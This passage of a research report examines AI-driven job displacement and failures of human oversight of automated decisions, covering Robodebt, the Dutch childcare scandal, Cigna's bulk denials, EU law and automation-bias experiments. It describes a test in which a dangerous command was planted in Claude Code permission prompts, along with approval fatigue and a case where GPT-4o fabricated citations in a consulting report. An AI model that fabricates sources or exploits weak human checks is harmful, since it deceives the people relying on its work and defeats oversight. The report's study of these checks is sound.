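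Premature replacement also happened outside scripted work. Ford took back hundreds of engineers after quality problems with the AI systems that had replaced them, and other companies rehired content writers and software engineers. So the reversals show that employers misjudged AI, but not that they did so first or most often in routinized jobs.

### Call centers abroad

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the employment-tracking company Revelio Labs, provides better evidence that call centers are falling behind other office work. Worldwide call center headcount was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarterly readings with no such fall.

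Revelio Labs also compared jobs within middle-income countries. Call-center employment there followed the same trend as other office and administrative work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing. The comparison rules out a general slump in those countries and supports the claim that AI displaces people from routinized text and phone work before other office work. It can't completely isolate AI's effect, because call centers also lose work to better websites and to clients who cancel contracts.

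The Philippines, the largest call-center employer, seems at first to contradict this. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, calculated that call-center employment there nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, as reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). He explained the growth by the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something once it becomes cheaper.

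However, Slok's figure appears to cover the whole outsourcing industry. SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026* gives almost the same number, 1.9 million, for Philippine IT and business-process companies together. Many of those workers do accounting, engineering or hospital paperwork, so growth there could hide a decline in telephone work. Slok also pointed to falling unemployment in the Philippines and India, but national rates are too broad to show what is happening in one industry. Reliable figures for Indian call centers alone would help settle the matter.

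In IBPAP (2026), the industry's association expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers by 2028, whereas in 2022 it had aimed for 2.5 million. The new range runs from 3 percent below the 2025 workforce to 13 percent above it. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* gives forecasts for 2026 of 5.3 percent growth in revenue and 3.6 percent in employment. It also reports that job losses are hard to count because employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without formally dismissing them.

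### Translation

Translators choose their own words, unlike call-center agents who follow a script. But the industry standardized the form in which translators deliver their work, as Yamada (2026) explains in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*. Software splits a text into segments, often single sentences, and stores each one with its translation in a database called a translation memory. When a similar sentence appears later, the software offers the old translation and the agency pays less for the new one.

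In an invented example, a translator who earns 0.10 a word gets 2.00 for a new 20-word sentence. If the database holds a close match and the agency pays 60 percent of the rate for it, the translator gets 1.20. Yamada cites the researcher Joss Moorkens, who called this kind of division and monitoring "digital Taylorism".

The databases also contained millions of sentences paired with professional translations, which developers of translation software needed. Some large agencies trained their own systems on them. Translators now often correct a machine's draft, and each correction pairs an error with its fix, much as in the Codifier's Curse. This is one of the clearest cases in which earlier standardization supplied material for automation, but developers also collected translated government documents and film subtitles from the web. Yamada also acknowledges that language models learn mainly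 from ordinary text in single languages.

Standardization did not quickly reduce the number of translators. US employment of translators and interpreters grew 49.4 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to Michigan Public (2024), although anyone with a smartphone could already get free translations. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local US labor markets after Google Translate became an app in 2010 and found that translator employment was lower where people used it more. Both findings can be right if machine translation slowed the profession's growth without stopping it.

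Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of translators then fell markedly over five years, leaving their share of US employment almost 20 percent below its peak. In January 2024, more than a third of translators surveyed by the Society of Authors, a British writers' association, said they had lost work to generative AI, though those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Still, the order of events suggests that standardization made translation cheaper and easier for machines to learn from, while the timing of the job losses depended on how good the machines became.

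### Freelance projects

On sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients describe a piece of work, choose a freelancer, and rate the result. Clients can replace a freelancer with AI without reorganizing an office, so AI should affect these markets early.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding work that seemed easy to automate fell by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted job posts into 116 skill groups and used an AI model to judge which skills AI could replace. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three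 weeks.

The losses look smaller in freelancers' work histories than in job posts. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe research on Upwork in which writers and others in exposed fields got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. Posts count what clients ask for, including projects nobody takes, while work histories count the jobs that people already on the site win, so one can fall without the other.

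Demand for writing fell early and far, which neither main theory easily explains. A freelancer who writes a blog post has a good deal of discretion, and no program can score the post reliably. The reason may be that a client can read the post in five minutes and decide whether it will do, even though writing lacks the automatic tests that make code easy to train on.

A more recent comparison comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in how people see AI's effect on work. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, divided each kind of work's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. In 43 of 63 categories, the result fit simple substitution, in which work that people take to ChatGPT loses ground on Upwork and other work gains it. About half would have fit if this ratio were unrelated to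 the changes on Upwork. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern, including 14 that lost ground despite relatively little ChatGPT use.

The report also gives changes between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| Kind of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, 2026 | Relative change in share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.45% | 1.27% | −31% |
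| Scripts and small utilities | 0.54% | 0.99% | −26% |
| Data entry and transcription | 0.37% | 1.09% | −22% |
| Virtual assistance | 0.28% | 3.20% | −6% |
| Software quality testing | 0.08% | 8.70% | +7% |
| Video and animation | 1.02% | 9.98% | +16% |

Data entry, which is highly routinized, content writing, which is not, and short scripts, which are easy to test, each lost between a fifth and a third of their share of posts in a year. Virtual assistants do a lot of routine scheduling and email, but their share hardly changed. A category's share can fall while its number of posts grows. Even so, ranking the categories by routineness would have predicted these changes poorly.

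A forecast based on task structure also had trouble with freelance work in Kenya. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, rated tasks from 1 to 10 on features such as how easily they can be split up, how much data exists for them, and how much they depend on context. The model combined these ratings into a score for how badly AI might hurt a worker's livelihood, then subtracted the benefit of faster unpaid work, such as writing proposals to clients.

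| Freelancers in Latif's study | Modeled vulnerability | Average worry about losing work to AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Web and software developers | 0.37 | 2.00 |
| Transcribers | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Virtual assistants | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Writers | 0.05 | 2.44 |

Writers were the most worried group, although they were the safest according to the model. Latif interviewed 20 of the 52 freelancers surveyed in Nairobi in 2024, and the groups are too small for worry alone to refute the model. But the fall in demand for writing elsewhere suggests that the writers had reason to worry. Drafting scored only 4 out of 10 for available data in the model, which seems far too low for AI that learns from enormous amounts of text. One developer told Latif that writing work dropped at first, and that clients then came back for people who could edit and improve AI output.

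Prices can fall even where AI doesn't do the work. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025, of whom 21 used AI and 16 thought it was replacing freelance work. One had belonged to a group with an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, and now saw people charging one to three. Another said that clients justified low offers by telling her they could do the job with AI, a claim that can get them a discount even if it's false. Hasan calls the result an "adoption bind", because each freelancer has to use AI to keep up while the same tools make everyone's work look less valuable. The interviews can't show how often this happens.

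The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests whether AI agents can deliver entire freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

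That rise may soon make some of the Upwork findings out of date. Chin and colleagues suggest that clients still hire freelancers for finished products such as videos, but the job posts they studied end in June 2026. If an agent succeeds on 41 percent of projects, a client who gave it 100 would have to inspect them all to find the 59 that fell short. Someone who can't judge a video or a floor plan might still pay a professional to avoid having to check the work.

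### Software

Software development best separates the theories because developers have wide discretion and produce results that a computer can test. AI now writes much of their code, although nobody had to turn programming into a script first. According to figures reported by Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

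People still have to decide what the program should do and notice when it does the wrong thing. A web developer in Hasan's study said that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a project with AI, then get stuck and need someone fairly senior to finish it. Similarly, in Latif's model, writing and maintaining code has a vulnerability of 0.81, while clarifying what the client wants has a vulnerability of −0.05. The second score is low partly because freelancers do much of that work unpaid.

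Web development's share of freelance job posts on Upwork fell by 1.98 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, the largest drop of any category, while mobile development's share rose by 2.27 points, the largest gain. Developers can test both kinds of program, so ease of testing doesn't explain the difference. Clients may now make simple websites themselves and commission apps that they would once have thought too expensive. Teutloff and colleagues had earlier found that demand was growing for machine-learning programming but falling for beginners in the kinds of work that AI complements.

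The growth in freelance quality testing fits the idea that people move from writing code to checking it, though ordinary growth in app development could also explain the increase. Software is a clear exception to the expected order of AI use. It is less certain that software is also an exception for job displacement, because employers have kept many developers to direct and review what AI writes.

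### Warehouses and delivery

In Amazon's warehouses, scanners record each item a worker handles, and software sets the pace. Yet employment there grew enormously while managers were collecting these data, so close measurement and repetition were not enough to put these workers among the first to be replaced.

A scanner's log records when a worker picked up a bottle of shampoo, but not how the worker's hand found it among other items and gripped it without crushing it. Robots could already carry shelves, but they needed that information, and better hands and cameras, before they could pick items too. Managers were using these logs to set targets long before the data helped engineers replace workers.

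Amazon's headcount per facility has started to fall as its robots improve. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-2025 that Amazon had more than a million robots, and that its average facility employed about 670 people in 2024, the fewest in 16 years. According to internal documents that The New York Times described that October, the company hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033 while selling about twice as many products. This is only a plan, and layoff counts would not include jobs that were never filled.

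Warehousing refutes the broad forecast that AI will take over the most measured work first. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim, which covers only work AI can already do. But it weakens the argument that measuring a job prepares it for automation, because the numbers managers wanted didn't provide the information needed to automate the work.

Equitable Growth's *Automated and algorithmic management is already here, invisibly shaping job quality* describes interviews by Diana Enriquez and Janet Vertesi with people who worked for Uber, Lyft and Amazon. Apps had taken over part of a middle manager's job and left the rest to the workers. Customers' ratings can affect a worker's evaluation without any manager stepping in. In another study, customers used doorbell cameras to watch, instruct and punish delivery drivers. The employer kept the drivers but automated much of their supervision.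 Meaningful oversight can be lost this way even though the driving job remains, because a driver with an unfair rating may have nobody to persuade.

### Whether monitoring leads to replacement

Monitoring is now too common to be a good predictor by itself. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software, from scheduling shifts to tracking the tone of phone calls. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes the survey.

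| Firms using software to | United States | Four European countries, average | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least one of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruct workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

The definition is broad enough to include software without any AI. A firm that uses a program to draw up the weekly rota counts as an adopter, as does one that records every keystroke. But in the United States, more than three quarters of managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses, so simple scheduling can't account for the high figures there.

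If nine in ten American firms use monitoring tools, their use does little to predict which firms will replace people. The 21 percent of service leaders who cut agents because of AI come from a different survey, but the contrast suggests that many employers monitor staff without replacing them. A useful test would compare firms that monitor the same kind of job more or less closely and see which ones cut hiring.

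The OECD survey has more direct evidence about control. Among managers whose firms used these tools, 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 percent said they could not follow the software's reasoning. These answers concern decisions about workers, such as shift assignments, not customers. They still show that a manager can keep formal authority without the information needed to use it. The survey does not show whether these problems were worse in routinized jobs.

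Employers have also used records of their staff's work to train AI, as translation agencies did with stored translations. The company in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study recorded its agents' chats, and the developers of its AI assistant trained it on them, with particular attention to the best agents. The assistant initially made beginners more productive, but the study was too short to show whether the company later needed fewer of them. An employer can use the same recordings to coach, discipline or replace people, so their existence doesn't show which will happen.

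None of these studies follows the same firms from the introduction of monitoring to later cuts in staff. The OECD surveyed managers only once, Gartner surveyed different groups each year, and the platform data track posts rather than employers. Researchers would need records of each firm's monitoring before it adopted AI and of its hiring afterward, but US employers generally don't have to disclose how they monitor workers.

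## Case reports of automated decisions in welfare, insurance and credit

Welfare offices, insurers and credit agencies automated decisions about individuals long before language models existed. Inquiries, courts and journalists have reconstructed some of the failures in detail. Their accounts help test the claim that people lose meaningful oversight first in routinized work, because they describe who could have corrected a decision and whether anyone did.

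### From officials at a counter to designers of software

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described three stages in the history of large government agencies. At first, "street-level" officials deal with people directly and have wide discretion. Then "screen-level" staff enter information into fixed forms, and software does most of the assessment. Finally, in a "system-level" agency, computers handle routine cases from start to finish, while the remaining staff design the software, answer questions and deal with objections.

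Dutch student grants followed this path. Officials originally judged for themselves whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and they sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could afford to pay.

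The first computers came in the mid-1960s, to store records and print decisions. Printing from a template required fixed categories of decision. Those categories led to a standard assessment, which required the same information from every applicant. By the early 1980s, officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law specified the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers. A person assessed an application only if the student objected to the result.

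At each of these steps the work was standardized before it was automated, but often because of the computer, and the officers still had a great deal of discretion when the first machine arrived. Traffic fines changed even more abruptly. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could consider why the driver had been in a hurry. That year the government moved traffic offenses from criminal to administrative law, with fixed fines, and introduced a large computer system at the same time. Someone looking for long-routinized work in 1989 would not have chosen the police officer's job or the prosecutor's.

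Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the designers, who decide what vague legal terms mean and which databases to connect. In the student grant system, an administrative court later rejected the designers' translation of the rules on travel expenses. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every case, not only those handled by one official.

Automation also had benefits, since software can't be influenced by seeing who arrived by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions became legally sounder when software supported the whole assessment. Most errors occurred where it supported only part of the assessment and officials relied too heavily on the software. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspected that the screen-level stage was the worst of the three. Their account covers agencies that process thousands of similar files, and they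 left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a program that demanded money from Australian welfare recipients for supposed overpayments. It began as a 2015 budget measure, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported on it in 2023. Since 1991, the Department of Human Services had been comparing the income people declared with tax records and investigating the differences. This work was already fairly standardized before Robodebt, with written guidelines and a debt calculation tool.

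*Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, describes how an online system changed the process in July 2016. They worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government.

| | Earlier investigations | Online system |
|---|---|---|
| Who collected past pay records | A compliance officer, from the recipient and then usually the employer | The recipient |
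| What happened if records were missing | The officer could average annual income, but only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures | The system averaged annual income |
| Volume | About 20,000 investigations a year | About 783,000 assessments expected in 2016–17 |

Averaging caused errors because benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose a student stays employed by one company all year. She earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and earns nothing and claims a benefit in the other 13. Her annual income of 26,000 averages 1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, the system calculates an overpayment of 450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. She gets a bill for 5,850, although she reported her income correctly.

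She could remove the debt by entering her real earnings, but the system covered periods up to six financial years earlier. Nobody had warned people to keep their payslips that long, and some employers could no longer be contacted. Many former recipients never received the first letter because the agency had an old address.

In November 2014, before the program began, lawyers advised another department, Social Services, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as the legal magazine LSJ recounts. The inquiry found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. Recipients then discovered the errors themselves, and the Ombudsman received 331 complaints in the five months to March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. Members of an appeals tribunal, who could overrule the system in individual cases, rejected income averaging many times.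 But the program continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The Ombudsman's staff had plenty of time and authority, but their 2017 investigation missed the central flaw. They were satisfied that the method of calculating debts had not changed and that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. They criticized the letters, the website and the lack of help. The Royal Commission later concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results.

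By November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, the program had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Public criticism had been heavy for about three years by then. People had already found the errors, so better detection alone would not have ended the delay.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

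Officials and judges were involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority paid parents an advance toward the cost of childcare and calculated the final amount later. If parents could not account for even a small part of the cost, officials often reclaimed the entire year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The authority argued that the law left it no choice, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019.

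From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. For part of that time, the score took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff were not told why an application had scored high. They could ask for documents, but they couldn't judge whether the original suspicion was reasonable.

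The model was only one cause. News reports in 2013 about organized benefit fraud had pressured politicians to be tough, and anti-fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The National Ombudsman criticized one such case, involving about 300 families, in 2017. That year, a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers did not follow her advice. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. After a parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, the government resigned.

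The repayment rule was strict and standardized, which fits the claim that routinized work loses oversight early. But the judges, who had wide authority and legal training, failed along with the people who lacked discretion. They took years to change an interpretation that was ruining families.

### Doctors who denied claims in bulk

An employer can also routinize the human review of automated decisions. At Cigna, a large American health insurer, software checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on the company's list of acceptable diagnoses for each test or treatment. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. Former employees told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, that the doctors did not open patients' files. Company records showed that doctors signed more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, spending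 an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Each doctor also received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna disputed this account. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna members have sued over the practice.

Before this system, Cigna usually refused to pay on medical grounds only after a nurse had screened the claim and a doctor had reviewed it. Because this could cost a few hundred dollars, the company paid many cheaper claims without review. The expense of human review thus protected patients even when nobody reviewed their claims. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying for a certain nerve test without looking at any files. It added the test to the list after its officials estimated that doing so would produce 17,800 more denials a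 year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

Cigna's doctors had the training and formal authority to reverse a denial, but not the patient's records or the time to read them. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, who was also a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

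Few patients appeal. Cigna expected 5 percent of people to appeal this kind of denial, and PBS News Hour reports that customers appealed only about 0.2 percent of the more than 49 million denials that American insurers issued in 2021. In Cigna's Medicare plans for older people, by contrast, patients appealed about a fifth of refusals to approve care in advance, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. That means about 16 of every 100 refusals were reversed. These refusals did not come from the batch system, and the 80 percent figure can't be applied to people who didn't appeal, because those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But when hardly anyone appeals, a company that counted only successful appeals would learn very little about its errors.

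### A consulting report from 2025

Robodebt and Cigna's list relied on simple rules. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". A case from 2025 involved a language model and much less routinized work. Australia's employment department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalizes unemployed people who miss their obligations. Soon after the department published the review that July, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case.

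In a corrected version that October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. The model did not decide anyone's benefits, so the harm was much smaller than in the welfare cases. But the consultants and the officials who accepted their work were educated professionals with discretion, time and the authority to reject a draft, and they missed errors that anyone could have found by looking up the references. Rudge found the errors because he knew the field, and they lasted only a few months because the report was public.

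### Whether routinization caused the failures

Case reports can't show where oversight fails most often, because journalists and inquiries investigate disasters, not mistakes that a clerk noticed and corrected. Welfare agencies and insurers also make so many decisions that even a low error rate can produce a scandal, while a specialist who wrongly approves a few AI-written reports may never attract attention. The cases are more useful for showing what changed just before oversight failed.

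Robodebt gives the clearest comparison because the same department did the same kind of work under the same law before and after automation. Its compliance officers had followed written guidelines for years, yet a person took part in every investigation. Their review remained effective because they could legally require employers to supply payroll records to check the facts, they had to try this before using average income, and the department investigated only as many cases as they could handle. These safeguards were part of the official procedure, not hidden discretion that managers had overlooked.

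Under that procedure, officers could examine only about 20,000 discrepancies a year and presumably left many real overpayments alone. The available accounts describe how officers were supposed to work, but not how many mistakes they caught. Even so, routinization alone is a poor explanation for what followed. The department stopped collecting fortnightly records, the most protective part of its own routine, because doing so would have required officers to intervene, and the program could not have run at its speed and scale if they had to.

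The managers who designed Cigna's system also wanted to reduce spending. In the Netherlands, the law, the courts and the political campaign against fraud seem to have mattered more than cost. Routinization made each policy easier to apply to very large numbers of people. A Dutch official who judged every family individually could not have imposed the same mistake on tens of thousands, but might have treated some families unfairly for personal reasons.

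Outside review worked best when it was independent and people reached it. The Dutch court rejected the student-grant designers' reading of the travel rules, and the independent doctor in van Terheyden's case also overruled a standardized process, but in both cases someone first had to object. Australia's tribunal gave many people the right answer, but each ruling settled only one person's debt and left the program in place. An agency could avoid that problem by treating repeated reversals as a reason to suspend the rule, not just to correct individual files.

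### What EU law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right is hard to apply when a person formally makes the decision but nearly always follows a score.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked how the agency had calculated her score. It described its methods in general terms, kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lenders made the actual decisions. The lenders could not explain the formula because they had never seen it.

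The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that producing a credit score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. A bank employee's theoretical power to approve the loan did not make the process human. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relies on the German court's finding about how lenders behaved. An identical score might therefore fall outside the rule if bank staff regularly departed from it.

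Article 22 still allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This often means that a human becomes involved only after a complaint, so few decisions are reviewed when few people appeal.

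The European Commission proposed to stop framing the rule as a prohibition with limited exceptions, but a later draft by member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi (2026), a network that campaigns for digital rights.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much as de Prony's two workshops checked each other's sums. National or EU law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and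 border control.

These requirements are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, employment and benefits. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system without meeting Article 14 unless it significantly changed the system's design, although Article 22 would still apply.

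Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. The Act separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and a warning about automation bias would do little to help a doctor whose monthly scorecard counts only the number of cases cleared.

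## Experiments and usage records on human checking of AI output

Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that a person with enough time and authority to check a machine will do it reasonably well. Psychologists were testing this in simulated cockpits long before language models existed. AI companies now also have records of how often users approve or reject the actions an AI agent proposes.

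### Why people are poor monitors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about control rooms and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers automate a plant because they consider its operators slow and unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But she cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

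Closer attention would solve only part of the problem. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, or decides faster, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Operators also lose practice at running the plant by hand, which is the skill they need in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely step in, may need the most investment in training.

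Many of these operators were skilled and did varied work until automation made their jobs monotonous, so Bainbridge's argument does not depend on managers having already routinized the job.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simple flight simulator. All of them had gauges, and some also had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended actions. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students with the aid responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those with only gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

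### Workload, repetition, time pressure and accountability

Routinized jobs often combine heavy workloads, repetition and time pressure. Researchers have varied each of these, though rarely together.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had forty people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. But when people only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very well. This suggests that a clerk who approves automated decisions between phone calls is more likely to miss errors than one who only reviews decisions.

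Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on repeated permission prompts. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had until then asked for permission by default before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

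Repetition therefore seems to have weakened an already weak check, but it can't explain why about 83 percent of testers approved the command early on. They were working on a test project where a mistake would have no consequences for them, which may have made them careless, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. If the timing of the dangerous prompt wasn't random, the people who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers.

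An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. People refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent.

Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumor, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon correct estimates at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the consequences worse. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

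Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less of this bias among students who had to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. A manager who counts only cleared cases, as on the Cigna doctors' scorecards, holds reviewers accountable for speed instead.

### Approvals by experienced users

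Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention. Records of ordinary use fit both that description and a more favorable one.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40 percent, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps, up from about 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

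That is plausible, but an interruption shows that the user noticed something, not how much they missed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the change may be users adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it.

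In later figures from Anthropic, users approved 97 percent of prompts about individual commands but rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and people may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake. Still, a plan requires one substantial decision, while permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of yes-or-no answers a day.

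Programming still involves wide discretion, but approving commands had become a routinized task within it. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing approval of each action with the classifier as the default for most subscribers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company had an interest in the result, since its customers get more done when the agent doesn't stop for approval.

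People at Google DeepMind still steer or contribute to 88 percent of code changes, which suggests closer human involvement. In a heading of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new model, Google similarly writes that some parts of AI research are being automated "but humans remain involved". However, being involved requires much less than checking. An engineer who writes a one-line instruction and accepts whatever comes back has steered the change without reviewing it. The other 12 percent of changes may have had automatic tests but no human guidance.

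### Policies that rely on human oversight

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that research of this kind undermines a common way of regulating AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions, and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. He also argues that the policies may cause harm, because they make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame a front-line employee for its errors.

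Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova described an earlier, more encouraging example in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

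They also had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could judge the case without the score. Cigna's doctors had no comparable information in front of them. The Allegheny study weakens any claim that human oversight always fails, but it is also the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

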